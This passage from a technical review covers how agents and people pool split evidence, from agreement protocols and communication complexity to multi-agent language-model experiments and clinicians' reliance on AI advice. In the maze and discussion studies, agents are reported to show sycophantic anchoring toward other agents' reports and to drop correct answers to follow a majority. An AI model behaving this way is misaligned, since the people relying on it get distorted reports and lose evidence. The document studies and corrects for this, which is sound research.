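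Theorem 3.3 shows that this happens with any number of bits whenever the first weight is larger than the second. If we instead swap the first two weights, making them 0.15 and 0.20, the second agent's estimate after a bet on 1 is 0.85 or 0.45. Its bet then reveals b₂, and the first agent can choose the action that all three bits support.

Shi and colleagues also trained small neural networks on a five-round version of the task. Networks that exchanged probabilities reduced their squared error as predicted, and those that exchanged actions stalled, also as predicted. The advantage of exchanging probabilities depends on their accuracy, though. In the paper's maze experiments, probabilities that language models stated in words were often no more useful than actions.

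### How often the choice differs, and what it costs

The table shows the cases in which the first bit is +1, so the agents always agree to bet on Y = 1. When the first bit is −1, the bets are reversed and the percentages are the same.

| Second bit | Third bit | M | Agreed bet is right | Bet based on all three bits | That bet is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.95 | 95% | Y = 1 | 95% |
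| +1 | −1 | 0.75 | 75% | Y = 1 | 75% |
| −1 | −1 | 0.65 | 65% | Y = 1 | 65% |
| −1 | +1 | 0.45 | 45% | Y = 0 | 55% |
| **Average** | | | **70%** | | **72.5%** |

The agreed bet differs from the pooled-evidence bet in a quarter of cases, but it is right only 2.5 percentage points less often. When the two differ, the pooled-evidence bet has a 55% chance of being right and the agreed bet has a 45% chance. That 10-point gap applies to a quarter of cases, which makes 2.5 points overall. In general, the average loss from failing to pool the evidence is the share of cases in which the actions differ, multiplied by how much better the pooled-evidence action is on average in those cases.

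The same share of differing choices can do far more harm. In another example from Shi and colleagues, a doctor and a model each check for a different finding, and a treatment is right unless both findings are absent. Both are absent in 22% of patients, and each of the other three combinations occurs in 26%. When the doctor's finding is absent, the treatment still has a 54% chance of being right (0.26 out of 0.48), so the doctor recommends it. The model does the same when its own finding is absent. They therefore always agree to treat and are wrong for 22% of patients, although the two findings together would always determine the right choice.

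The agreed action differs from the pooled-evidence action in 22% of cases here and 25% in the three-bit task, but the loss is 22 percentage points here and only 2.5 there. Counting only how often the two actions match would rank the agreement in the three-bit task as worse, even though its loss is smaller.

Squared error and decisions can also improve at different times. These are the figures for agents that exchange probabilities in the three-bit task and bet on the likelier outcome:

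| Messages exchanged | Expected squared error | Bet is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.21 | 70% |
| 2 | 0.1875 | 70% |
| 3 | 0.1775 | 72.5% |

The second message reduces the squared error more than twice as much as the third, but it never changes the bet, because it moves the estimate from 0.70 to either 0.85 or 0.55, and both favour Y = 1. Without the second message, though, the first agent couldn't use its third bit.

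### Agreeing at once on a poor action

The loss in the three-bit task is small, but Bedaywi and colleagues show how large such a loss can become when two agents exchange only the actions they think best. In their setting, the agents share one reward and know the joint distribution of their observations. The *communication complexity*, CC, is the smallest number of bits a protocol can use to reach the highest possible expected utility, however hard that protocol is to find.

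For example, suppose a doctor and a model each hold a number from 0 to 3, and all 16 combinations are equally likely. There are four treatments, also numbered from 0 to 3. The right treatment is the remainder when the sum of the two numbers is divided by 4, so if they hold 3 and 2, the right treatment is 1. The right treatment scores 1 if it is treatment 0 and 0.99 otherwise, and a wrong treatment scores 0.

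Each treatment is right with probability 1/4, whatever number the doctor holds. The doctor and the model both recommend treatment 0 because its reward is slightly higher, so they agree at once, with an expected utility of 0.25. Repeating the exchange changes nothing, because they would have made the same recommendations with any other numbers.

If each party instead sent its number, using two bits each, the expected utility would be 0.9925. No protocol can reach that utility with fewer than four bits, because it would have to tell all 16 cells of the 4-by-4 table of combinations apart. Messages can only narrow the table to a rectangle, and any rectangle of more than one cell contains two combinations that need different treatments. CC is therefore 4, and the agreed action earns 1/4, which is 2^(−CC/2).

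With two numbers instead of four, this is the two-coin problem, which has a CC of 2 and an expected utility of 1/2. With 16 numbers, the CC is 8 and the agreed action has an expected utility of 1/16. In each case the parties do no better than someone who always chooses treatment 0 without seeing either number.

### Lasting agreement and its guarantee

The same paper proves that the result can't be worse than this if the agreement is lasting and no reward is negative. Agreement is lasting if every party would consider the same action best given any observation that the conversation hasn't ruled out. If the best protocol has an expected utility of α, lasting agreement has an expected utility of at least α × 2^(−CC/2).

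The proof compares the agreed action with the best protocol, which divides the table of combinations into rectangles and takes one action in each. Let u be what that protocol earns in one rectangle. In lasting agreement, the party that knows the row never prefers the protocol's action to the agreed one, so the agreed action earns at least u over the full width of the rectangle's rows. By the same reasoning, it earns at least u over the full height of the rectangle's columns. So u² is at most the product of these two earnings.

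The rectangles fill the table without overlapping, so these products add up to the square of U, the agreed action's total expected utility. The sum of the u² is therefore at most U². The u values add up to α, so if there are z of them, their squares add up to at least α²/z. So U is at least α/√z. A protocol with CC bits creates at most 2^CC rectangles, which gives the bound.

The guarantee is often far below what the parties actually achieve. In the three-bit task, the parties need to exchange only two bits to find the best action. The second agent sends b₂, and the first announces the action that all three bits support. With a CC of 2 and an α of 0.725, the theorem guarantees only that the agreed bet is right at least 36% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin, but the bet is right 70% of the time. The bound is exact for games like the one with four treatments, where each observation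 is worthless alone. It becomes weaker with more than two parties, because more of the evidence can be split into observations that are worthless alone.

Lasting agreement can also take a long time to reach. In another game from Bedaywi and colleagues, two parties each hold a whole number. The numbers are either equal or adjacent, and the parties must decide which. Suppose the numbers run from 1 to 9, and each equal pair is 1.5 times as likely as each adjacent pair. A party with a number from 2 to 8 gives "equal" a probability of 1.5/3.5, or 43%, and says "different". A party with a 1 or a 9 has only one adjacent number, so it gives "equal" a probability of 1.5/2.5, or 60%, and says "equal".

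If both hold a 5, both say "different" in the first round, which tells each that the other has neither a 1 nor a 9. The range shrinks to 2 to 8, and since neither number is at either end of it, both say "different" again. After four rounds of agreeing on the wrong answer, only 5 is left, and they switch to "equal". If they always stopped as soon as their answers matched, they would be right about 64% of the time, whereas lasting agreement in this example is always right.

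The number of rounds grows in proportion to the range. With numbers up to 1,000,001, two parties that both hold the middle number need 500,001 rounds, although either could send its number in full with 20 bits. Two bits are enough for any range if each party says whether its number is odd or even, because the numbers are equal exactly when the answers match. The large number of rounds doesn't contradict the proofs that agreement comes quickly, because those proofs concern agreement within ε, not agreement that will never change.

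### Messages designed for the decision

The odd-or-even messages work because they contain exactly the information needed for the decision, although neither message recommends an action. Bedaywi and colleagues give an algorithm that designs such messages for any game in which a short, useful protocol exists. The algorithm requires a complete table of the game, listing the probability of each pair of observations and the reward of each action for that pair.

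The algorithm first chooses a small number of sets of observations for each party, such as the odd numbers, and replaces the exact rewards with averages over observations that belong to the same sets. It chooses the sets so that this averaging hardly changes the expected reward of any action over any rectangle of the table. The parties then tell each other only which of these sets contain their observations, and they take the action with the highest expected utility given those messages.

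A simplified game that uses the averaged rewards shows why this works. The best short protocol for the real game does almost as well in the simplified one. No protocol can do better in the simplified game than revealing every set membership, because that game's rewards depend on nothing else. Revealing the memberships earns exactly the same in both games, because the simplified rewards are true averages of the real ones.

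The result's utility is within δ of α, the utility of the best short protocol, where δ is now an allowed loss of utility. The number of bits doesn't depend on how many observations are possible, but it can grow exponentially with the length of that best protocol. Some such growth seems unavoidable, because unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false, no efficient algorithm can always design perfect protocols with fewer than roughly 2^(CC−2) bits, where CC is the number of bits the best protocol needs. If the best protocol needs ten bits, this bound is roughly 256.

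Choosing the messages at random doesn't work either. In the paper's example game, one party sees one of n observations, and a single well-chosen bit from that party is enough to make the action right every time. If n is a million and the party instead sends a random ten-bit summary, the action is right at most 51.6% of the time on average.

### What each approach needs to know

The advantage of agreement protocols is that they don't need such a table. Collina and colleagues' protocol for actions, like the version for probabilities, learns from observed outcomes instead. It requires only that both parties' estimates meet the calibration condition, so a doctor can still use impressions that nobody has recorded as data.

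The designed protocol is more sensitive to errors in the table. If the table is wrong, the messages may omit important information, and the chosen action may not be the best one given the information they do include. The protocol is also more demanding for the doctor, who would have to report which of an algorithm's sets a finding belongs to instead of recommending a treatment.

The table can also become impractically large. Suppose each party has 100,000 possible observations. The table then needs ten billion entries for the probabilities alone, but each party could send its whole observation in 17 bits. For the odd-or-even game, with an allowed loss of 0.1, the paper's formula gives 800 bits before an unspecified constant. This is a worst-case bound, and the algorithm may find much shorter messages, but the paper is theoretical and includes no tests of it. Nobody could write down the table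 for a medical image, where a short summary would save the most communication.

Small CC is still a weaker requirement than the weak learning condition, which implies it, so the designed protocol can succeed in cases that the guarantees for agreement don't cover. But someone has to know the game to design the protocol. The hospital with four treatments could raise its expected utility from 0.25 to 0.9925 with four bits if it knew how the two numbers determine the right treatment. An agreement protocol can start without that knowledge, but it would recommend treatment 0 every day, and neither party could find a better choice from its own records.

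## Language-model agents who each hold part of the evidence

Researchers who test language-model agents (programs that prompt a language model and pass on its replies) can hand out the evidence themselves, so unlike a hospital, they can usually compute the pooled-information posterior M. In most of their tasks the combined evidence settles the question, so M equals the outcome Y and there is no irreducible error. A wrong answer then means either that some evidence never reached the decision or that the agents reasoned badly about the evidence that did. To separate the two causes, several studies also give all the evidence to a single agent.

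### Two connectors

Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, tested language models on a variant of the two-coin problem. One agent has the specifications a customer ordered, the other has those of the product delivered, and the question is whether they are compatible. If only the connector mattered and there were two equally likely connector types, this would be the two-coin problem. The tested version also included capacity and temperature requirements, so the agents' separate probabilities carried some information.

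Combining those probabilities with a formula gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases for each of three models from the Qwen and Gemma families. When a program forwarded the specifications themselves to a model, the model got all 60 right. Both Qwen models had stated their own probabilities exactly, so their errors came from the format of the messages, not from poor estimates.

In one task, three agents each had a sensor reading that was 70% reliable, and the readings were conditionally independent. The same formula recovered M exactly for both Qwen models on this task. Chu and Shen also built a noisy version of the two coins and calculated how much information exact probabilities would lose in nine settings. The larger Qwen model's measured loss was within about 0.03 bits of the calculated loss in all nine.

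The theory therefore predicts how real language models behave, at least when they estimate well and a formula combines their estimates. Combining evidence is a separate skill from estimating. In another task, one agent sent a complete table of 1,024 yes-or-no entries to a model that knew which entry mattered. The model still got only 22 of 25 cases right, and got all 25 only when it was allowed more reasoning.

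### Half a maze each

In the maze experiments of Shi and colleagues, the agents have to interpret each other's messages themselves. Each maze is a 6-by-6 grid with one correct route from the top left to the bottom right. Each of the two agents has a map showing a random half of the cells, with no overlap. Before every move, the agents take turns sending messages over four rounds, and the last speaker's choice becomes the pair's move, whether or not they agree. One wrong move ends the attempt.

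The study tests four OpenAI models: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. Both agents in a pair use the same model, and each pair attempts each of 30 test mazes ten times. Messages contain only a proposed move in one condition and a probability for each of the four directions in another.

In the chained-parity model of the previous section, exchanging probabilities was clearly better. In the mazes, it was slightly better for GPT-4.1-mini and about the same or worse for the other three models. The theorem assumes that each number is the speaker's correct posterior, but language models' stated probabilities often are not correct posteriors.

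An alternative is to ask a model the same question ten times and send the share of answers for each direction. This helped GPT-4.1-mini but not GPT-5.4-nano, whose repeated answers were often far more uniform than accurate.

Sending more text didn't help either. When GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano passed on their full responses, including reasoning, their success rate was close to zero in every round. Yet GPT-5.4-nano solves more than 85% of the mazes when it has the whole map.

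### Undoing the pull towards the other agent

Shi and colleagues consider two ways an agent's stated probability can go wrong. The agent may be systematically too confident or too cautious. It may also move its report towards whatever the other agent just said, regardless of its own evidence. They call this second error sycophantic anchoring, after sycophancy, the well-documented tendency of language models to go along with the people they talk to.

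If p is the speaker's correct posterior and v is the other agent's last message, the distorted report is

r = 1/2 + c(p − 1/2) + λ(v − 1/2).

The number c scales confidence, so a value above 1 exaggerates it and a value below 1 understates it. The number λ is the strength of the pull towards v.

Suppose both are 1/2, so that the speaker reports the average of its own estimate and the other's. It reports 0.7 if its correct estimate is 0.6 and it has just heard 0.8, and also if its correct estimate is 0.8 and it has just heard 0.6. A listener who knows both the report r and the previous message v can tell these cases apart by calculating the correct estimate, p = 2r − v, but the report alone isn't enough.

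This correction doesn't require knowing c or λ. In past cases where one agent said 0.8 and the other replied 0.7, the event happened 60% of the time, so a program can replace the reply with 0.6. Theorem 4.1 proves that this recovers p exactly for any positive c and any λ, assuming unlimited past cases, a correction rule flexible enough to fit them, and a correct previous message. The corrected reports are also conversation-calibrated. If c is zero, the speaker only echoes the other agent, so its own estimate can't be recovered.

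A distorted message that the listener doesn't correct for can be worse than no message. In the three-bit task, suppose the first agent has announced 0.70, so the second agent's correct reply is either 0.55 or 0.85. With c = 1/2 and λ = 1, it instead reports 0.725 or 0.875, respectively. A listener who adopts whichever of the two correct values is closer to the report will choose 0.85 in both cases. This adds 0.045 to the expected squared error, whereas ignoring the message and staying at 0.70 would add 0.0225.

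To test the correction, Shi and colleagues trained small neural networks on the mazes and artificially added both distortions. Success fell from round to round, but a correction based on both the report and the previous message recovered nearly all of the loss. The experiments with the GPT models show that their reports were poorly calibrated, but don't measure how much of the miscalibration was due to anchoring.

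### Part of the gain is a habit of the mazes

For the GPT models, Shi and colleagues trained the correction on 100 other mazes. After four rounds, the correction at least doubled the average success rate of stated probabilities for all four models.

The gain in success is smaller than it sounds, because one mistake ends a maze, so a small improvement in accuracy per move can double the share of mazes finished. The shortest possible route has ten moves. If errors are independent, a pair that is right on 80% of moves finishes 11% of ten-move mazes, and a pair that is right on 86% finishes 22%. The pairs still succeeded far less often than the small networks trained for the task.

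Some of the improvement also has nothing to do with communication. Since the route runs from the top left to the bottom right, the correct move is down or right 97% of the time. A correction trained on past mazes could improve the score just by giving less weight to "up" and "left".

To check this, Shi and colleagues tried a crude rule on two of the models. Whenever a model's most probable move was up or left, they replaced its probabilities with 50% for down and 50% for right. For GPT-5.4-nano, this worked about as well as the trained correction, so most of that model's gain could come from the layout of the mazes. For GPT-5, the trained correction was slightly better after several rounds, which is modest evidence that the agents used each other's corrected probabilities.

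The correction can't add evidence that the messages lack. If both agents correctly report 1/2, as in the two-coin example, the correction leaves them at 1/2.

### Hidden profiles

A more common test of pooling, called a hidden profile, comes from social psychology. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus studied groups in which the facts everyone knew favoured a wrong answer, while facts held by individual members pointed to the right one when combined.

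*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 such tasks for language models. In one, four agents choose where to send people in an emergency. They all know that a city to the west and a town to the east are ready to receive people, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to a hill in the north. One agent also knows that the water level is just below the bridge to the city, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to the town, and the fourth that a fire is blocking the truck. No one of these facts rules out a route by itself, but together they rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the hill.

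Nobody tells the agents that their facts differ. They discuss the question over several rounds, and then each gives an answer. The score is the average accuracy of these answers, so the agents don't have to agree.

Li and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. Accuracy ranged from 8% to 22% across models before discussion and averaged 30.1% after it. A single agent with all the facts averaged 80.7%. The groups therefore fell about 70 points short of a perfect score, with about 19 points due to errors that a fully informed agent also makes and the other 51 due to the splitting of the facts.

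This contrast comes partly from how the researchers chose the tasks. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of them, and the researchers kept only those on which GPT-4.1 agents scored at least 80% when given all the facts and at most 20% before discussion when the facts were split among them. But this selection doesn't determine how much discussion will help.

To find out where discussion fails, Li and colleagues changed its format on 18 of the tasks:

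| Format | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 4% | 17% |
| An extra agent summarises every round | 24% | 71% |
| Structured exchange, then a vote | 80% | 73% |
| Every agent's facts disclosed at the start | 93% | 98% |

In the structured exchange, each agent shares one or two facts and gives a reason why the leading option may be wrong. The agents do far better, even though they don't learn that their facts differ.

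The last row shows that these models can combine the facts once they have them. In ordinary discussion, they settle on what everyone already knew, and the decisive facts never come up. Asking for disclosure is less effective than enforcing it. On three of the tasks, telling the agents to share all information raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to only 47%.

The baselines in the table are strangely low. GPT-4.1 scored 32% after ordinary discussion on the benchmark's 58 four-agent tasks, but 4% on this sample. The sample may have been unusually hard, so the improvements could be smaller on other tasks.

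The maze agents that passed on their full responses may not have shared the map, so their results need not contradict the last row. They sent only what they had written, whereas the HiddenBench agents' facts reached the others in full. Sentences are probably also easier to merge than two half-maps.

A program can also decide who speaks next. In *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), the agents give probabilities after each message, and the program then chooses one of them to challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement or contribute a new fact. The best version averaged 83% on HiddenBench across 12 models, compared with 26% when agents took turns and about 70% for a single agent with all the facts. A group can beat the fully informed agent because that agent makes mistakes too. However, the steered groups' scores are all multiples of 1/45, which suggests they come from 45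 of the tasks, while the other scores appear to cover all 65.

### Agreement and accuracy scored separately

None of these scores shows how often the agents agreed on a wrong answer. *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks* (Gao, 2026) measured this in a staffing task. Four agents read the same brief, from which they can compute how many workers each of three roles needs. Each agent also has one private fact about the coming week. The agents exchange estimates over ten rounds, and the group's decision for each role is the median.

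Gao counts a decision as accurate if it is within one worker of the full-information answer for every role. The agents are not told to agree, but they count as agreeing if their estimates for each role differ by at most one worker. In a harder version, six agents also have to notice that two facts describe the same contract and that another contract has been cancelled.

The models were three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5. Each row of the table covers 240 runs.

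| Task and messages | Agreed | Accurate | Both | Agreements that were inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic task, with explanations | 223 | 221 | 220 | 1% |
| Basic task, numbers only | 21 | 8 | 8 | 62% |
| Harder task, with explanations | 100 | 164 | 92 | 8% |
| Harder task, numbers only | 38 | 2 | 1 | 97% |

When agents shared explanations, agreement was a good sign that the group had pooled its facts, but when they shared only numbers, agreement was rare and usually a false consensus. In 72 runs of the harder task with explanations, the median was accurate even though the agents still disagreed, so a rule that accepted only agreed answers would have rejected it.

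The numbers did contain the missing information. Suppose the brief implies ten workers and each of the four private facts adds two. Each agent knows one fact, so it starts at 12, but the right answer is 18. An agent that sees three colleagues at 12 could infer that each of them has a fact worth two workers and add those six to its own estimate. If it averages the estimates instead, it stays at 12. An ideal reasoner would make the inference, as in Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's indirect communication, but the models almost never reached the right answer. All eight successes with numbers alone in the basic task came from one model, Claude Opus 5.5.

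Gao requested low reasoning effort throughout, so the models might infer more with a higher setting. The 240 runs reuse eight versions of each task, which makes the percentages less certain than 240 independent runs would make them. There is no score for a single agent with all the facts, so it's unclear how much of the agents' trouble with the harder task came from the facts themselves.

### Dissent that disappears

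An agent with the right answer may also give way to a majority before it has persuaded anyone. *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the answers agents gave the group with their answers to a separate, private query. In the main task, five agents choose between two job candidates. The shared briefing favours the weaker candidate, but a count of all the agents' private findings shows that the other is stronger. In each of three rounds, an agent states a public answer and may disclose one finding. The group's answer is the most common final statement, so a split vote can count as a success. Mansuri and colleagues measure how much discussion improves on a vote taken beforehand.

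They summarise the process with three rates. An agent that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway with probability c (unrelated to the c in the maze study). If it does, it also adopts that answer privately with probability a. If it speaks up instead, agents reconsider, and γ is the net rate at which this moves them towards the right answer. When nearly everyone is wrong, the share of agents with the right answer is multiplied each round by

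1 + (1 − c)γ − ca.

The minority grows only if this is above 1, which requires c to be below γ/(γ + a). With γ = 0.3 and a = 0.2, a group can recover if agents hide their disagreement less than 60% of the time. If a rises to 0.6, the limit drops to about 33%.

The nine models behaved roughly as this predicts. Discussion helped less the further a group was above its limit, both on this task and on HiddenBench, though the relation was unclear on a question-answering benchmark. Instructing agents to value the team's cohesion made them hide disagreement more often. Groups recovered from wrong majorities more often than predicted, because the formula doesn't account for agents disclosing new facts.

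The study's term "withheld dissent" is misleading for some of the cases it covers, because an agent counts as withholding if its earlier private answer opposed the majority and it now states the majority's answer, even if its private answer has changed too. In a follow-up with four models, the researchers replaced each public statement with the agent's private answer. This helped only GPT-4o-mini, the oldest of the four. The others had little hidden dissent to reveal because their public statements already matched their private answers.

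The problem was that the agents' private answers also moved to the majority's. Models that reason before they answer did this more often, and they tended to disclose findings that supported their own choice. Turning reasoning off or to its lowest setting increased the gain from discussion in all six models tested. GPT-4o-mini, though weaker, gained more from discussion because it disclosed more of the decisive findings.

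### Newer models and mixed pairs

Newer models are better at using all the evidence when they have it, but they are not reliably better at pooling it when it is split among them. On HiddenBench, Gemini-2.5-Pro, from 2025, had the best score after ordinary discussion at 67%, while one agent with all the facts scored 98%. The GPT-5 versions did not do much better than the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a 2026 model that Babu and colleagues tested, scored 43% when the facts were split among agents and 95% with all of them.

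Gao tested still newer models and got more encouraging results. In the basic staffing task with explanations, five of the six models reached an accurate agreement in at least 39 of 40 runs. In the harder version, Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in all 40 runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 38, but no version of GPT-5.6 did so in more than five. These tasks differ too much from HiddenBench for the results to show a trend.

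These groups consist only of AI agents, so any conclusion about a doctor and a model is an inference. Some of the failures should be milder in such a pair. Mansuri and colleagues' limit applies when an agent sees the answers of at least three others. It disappears when the agent sees only one other answer, because one other agent can't outvote a dissenter. A doctor also knows that the model hasn't examined the patient, whereas the HiddenBench agents had no warning that their facts differed. But a warning may not be enough. On the three tasks where Li and colleagues tried one, it raised GPT-4.1's accuracy only from 23% to 37%.

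The correction for distorted reports would be harder to apply to a person because it needs many past cases with known outcomes, and a doctor's habits may change once a program starts adjusting the numbers. People also struggle with hidden profiles. On the same three tasks, human groups reached 39% after discussion, compared with 60% for people who had all the facts from the start.

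## People advised by AI, measured against the best use of both parties' information

A radiologist's evidence, unlike the language-model agents', includes years of experience that nobody has written down. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore replace the pooled-information posterior M with a standard they can estimate from an experiment's records. This standard is the score a rational decision-maker would get if they saw the recorded information on each case and knew how it relates to the outcome.

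### Choosing between two answers

For each case, the method needs the answer the person gave before seeing the AI's recommendation, the recommendation itself, the features of the case (such as the image) and the outcome. The rational decision-maker sees everything except the outcome and submits either the person's answer or the AI's. It knows the joint distribution of all four, so it knows how often each party is right in each kind of case.

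Suppose a doctor and an AI each judge from scans whether 100 patients have a disease. Some scans are sharp and others are blurred. A correct decision scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0.

| Cases | Patients | Doctor right | AI right | Right if the better party decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 60 | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| Different answers, sharp scan | 20 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Different answers, blurred scan | 20 | 14 | 6 | 14 |
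| **Total** | **100** | **72** | **76** | **84** |

The *rational baseline*, 76 here, is the best score from always following the same party. The *rational benchmark* is the best score from choosing case by case. The rational decision-maker gets 84 by following the AI on sharp scans and the doctor on blurred ones. The difference of 8 is the *value of rational complementation*, the most that combining the two answers can add to the better party's score.

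The benchmark is a lower standard than acting on M. In six of the cases where both parties give the same answer, that answer is wrong, so the rational decision-maker is wrong too. Someone who pooled the underlying evidence might have caught some of these errors. A person who reconsiders a case after agreeing with the AI could in principle exceed the benchmark, although Guo and colleagues describe it as an upper limit on anyone's performance in the experiment.

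### Why the rate of agreement is a poor measure

Many studies measure reliance by how often people accept the AI's recommendation, which includes cases where they would have given the same answer anyway. Guo and colleagues exclude these cases and define the *reliance level* as the share of initial disagreements in which the person submits the AI's answer. The rational decision-maker does so in 20 of the 40 disagreements, so the appropriate reliance level is 50%.

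A doctor can match this level and still decide badly. Suppose doctor A follows the AI in a random half of the disagreements, while doctor B follows it on every sharp scan and on a random half of the blurred ones.

| | AI followed in disagreements | Right first answers lost | Wrong first answers corrected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the AI | 100% | 18 | 22 | 76 |
| Doctor A | 50% | 9 | 11 | 74 |
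| Doctor B | 75% | 11 | 19 | 80 |
| Rational benchmark | 50% | 4 | 16 | 84 |

Doctor A relies on the AI exactly the right amount but does worse than someone who always copies it. Doctor B, who relies on the AI too much, does better than both of them.

To separate the two problems, Guo and colleagues calculate the best score possible at the person's own reliance level. The *reliance loss* is the benchmark minus that score. The *discrimination loss* is the rest of the shortfall, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. They divide both by the value of complementation. Doctor A has no reliance loss and a discrimination loss of (84 − 74)/8 = 1.25. Doctor B has a reliance loss of (84 − 80)/8 = 0.5 and no discrimination loss.

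Another common definition of appropriate reliance is accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones, which means judging every decision in hindsight. The rational decision-maker in the example accepts four wrong recommendations and rejects six correct ones, so by this definition it both over-relies and under-relies on the AI, even though it made the best choices possible with the information it had.

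Guo and colleagues applied their method to three published experiments. In one, people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. They did better than either people or the AI alone, but gained only a small part of the value of complementation. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people over-rely on the AI. People did follow it more often than was ideal, but this accounted for little of their shortfall, most of which was discrimination loss.

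In the second experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Those who saw the AI's accuracy next to its prediction accepted its advice most often and also did best. But they would have done better by always following the AI, which would have put them just below the rational benchmark. The AI was so much better than the people that accepting more of its advice was almost bound to help, so a high acceptance rate is little evidence of good judgment.

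In the third experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a smaller reliance loss than those who saw the AI's prediction from the start, but a slightly larger discrimination loss. Predicting first seems to have helped people follow the AI at a more suitable rate, but not to choose better which cases to follow it in.

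Experiments show that clinicians can become much less accurate when an AI gives them wrong advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms with AI suggestions, 12 of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Over all 40 cases, the inexperienced group was correct about 62% of the time and the very experienced group about 71%, compared with 70% for the AI. The inexperienced radiologists would therefore have done better overall by copying every suggestion.

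The problem may not be specific to AI. In another study that the same paper summarises, Gaube and colleagues gave people advice written by humans and labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice reduced accuracy whichever label it had.

In routine practice, agreement is even harder to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) studied radiologists who used an AI to detect pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. Their disagreement with the AI fell sharply and then levelled off. They may have learned when the AI was reliable, or they may have stopped checking it. Follow-up scans, which provide some evidence about who was correct, were more likely to support radiologists who had diagnosed an embolism the AI had missed than those who had rejected one it had flagged. An agreement rate would count both kinds of override equally.

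A hospital that learns the outcomes could also track how often the AI's involvement turns a correct first answer into a wrong one, and how often it corrects a wrong one. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025), from which these rates are adapted, defines them for lists of possible answers, such as candidate diagnoses, but they also work for single decisions. Doctor A changes 9 of 72 correct first answers to wrong ones and corrects 11 of 28 wrong ones, whereas the rational decision-maker changes 4 correct answers to wrong ones and corrects 16. A hospital can calculate both rates without estimating a benchmark, as long as doctors record their first answers.

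### How much information the final decisions leave out

The same four researchers later removed the restriction to two answers. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024), in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, let the rational decision-maker give any probability it likes. The value of a piece of information is then how much it improves that decision-maker's expected score. People's decisions count as information too, on the reasoning that whatever people use must show up in what they decide. If D stands for their decisions, V for some other signal and R for the rational decision-maker's best expected score, the value that V adds is

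R(D and V) − R(D).

A large value means that people's decisions leave out useful information in V. If the value is small, either people have already used that information or V contains little of it.

With squared error, this measures one part of the error from failed aggregation. Let c be how often the event happens when people give the estimate a. If a depends only on the joint evidence, then

E[(M − a)²] = E[(M − c)²] + E[(c − a)²].

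The first term on the right comes from information missing from the estimate. The second comes from miscalibration, which a simple adjustment could correct. The information measure covers only the first term, so people's actual scores can be worse than it suggests.

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes an existing dataset in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes. Each person gave a probability, saw an AI's prediction and then gave a final probability. The paper reports that people's first answers carried about 15% of the value of all the recorded information, the AI's predictions about 65%, and people's final answers only 30%. People would therefore have kept more than twice as much of that value by copying the AI.

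The earlier paper examined seven features of the videos that other researchers had labelled by hand. Of these, a flickering face could have improved people's own answers most, and the AI's predictions already used most of the information it provided. People saw each prediction only as a probability, with nothing to direct them to the flicker. This helped them a little, but their final answers still missed much more of the flicker's information than the AI's predictions did.

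The 2025 paper also analyses a dataset of 34,783 predictions by 1,088 people on four yes-or-no tasks. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

| Task | Squared error the AI's advice could remove | Squared error it did remove | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 0.177 | 0.058 | 33% |
| Sarcasm | 0.163 | 0.037 | 23% |
| Census | 0.115 | 0.014 | 12% |
| Cities | 0.092 | 0.034 | 37% |

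If anything, these shares are too high, because the third column can include improvements in calibration, which the second leaves out. The paper concludes that the value of the AI's information predicts how much people improve. The art task fits that conclusion, since it is highest on both measures. But the AI's information was least valuable in the cities task, and people still improved more there than in the census task.

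### What explanations changed

Guo and colleagues tested whether explanations help people use what an AI adds. They asked 421 people to estimate house prices, first alone and then with AI advice, and disguised two of the six facts about each house to make them hard to interpret. One AI used all six facts, with some noise added, and the other used only the four that people could understand. The two were about equally accurate, but the first could add more to people's own guesses.

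One group of participants saw no explanation. A second saw SHAP values, a standard measure of how much each fact raised or lowered the AI's prediction. A third saw SHAP values with highlights on the facts through which the AI added most to what people usually knew. The table shows by how many percentage points the AI's advice reduced the average percentage error.

| | No explanation | SHAP | SHAP with highlights |
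|---|---|---|---|
| AI with all six facts | 5.96 | 5.88 | 6.94 |
| AI with four facts | 6.33 | 6.22 | 5.31 |

Ordinary SHAP values made almost no difference. The highlights added about one percentage point with the first AI, but people improved less with them when using the second AI. Highlighting probably helps only if the AI can point out something new.

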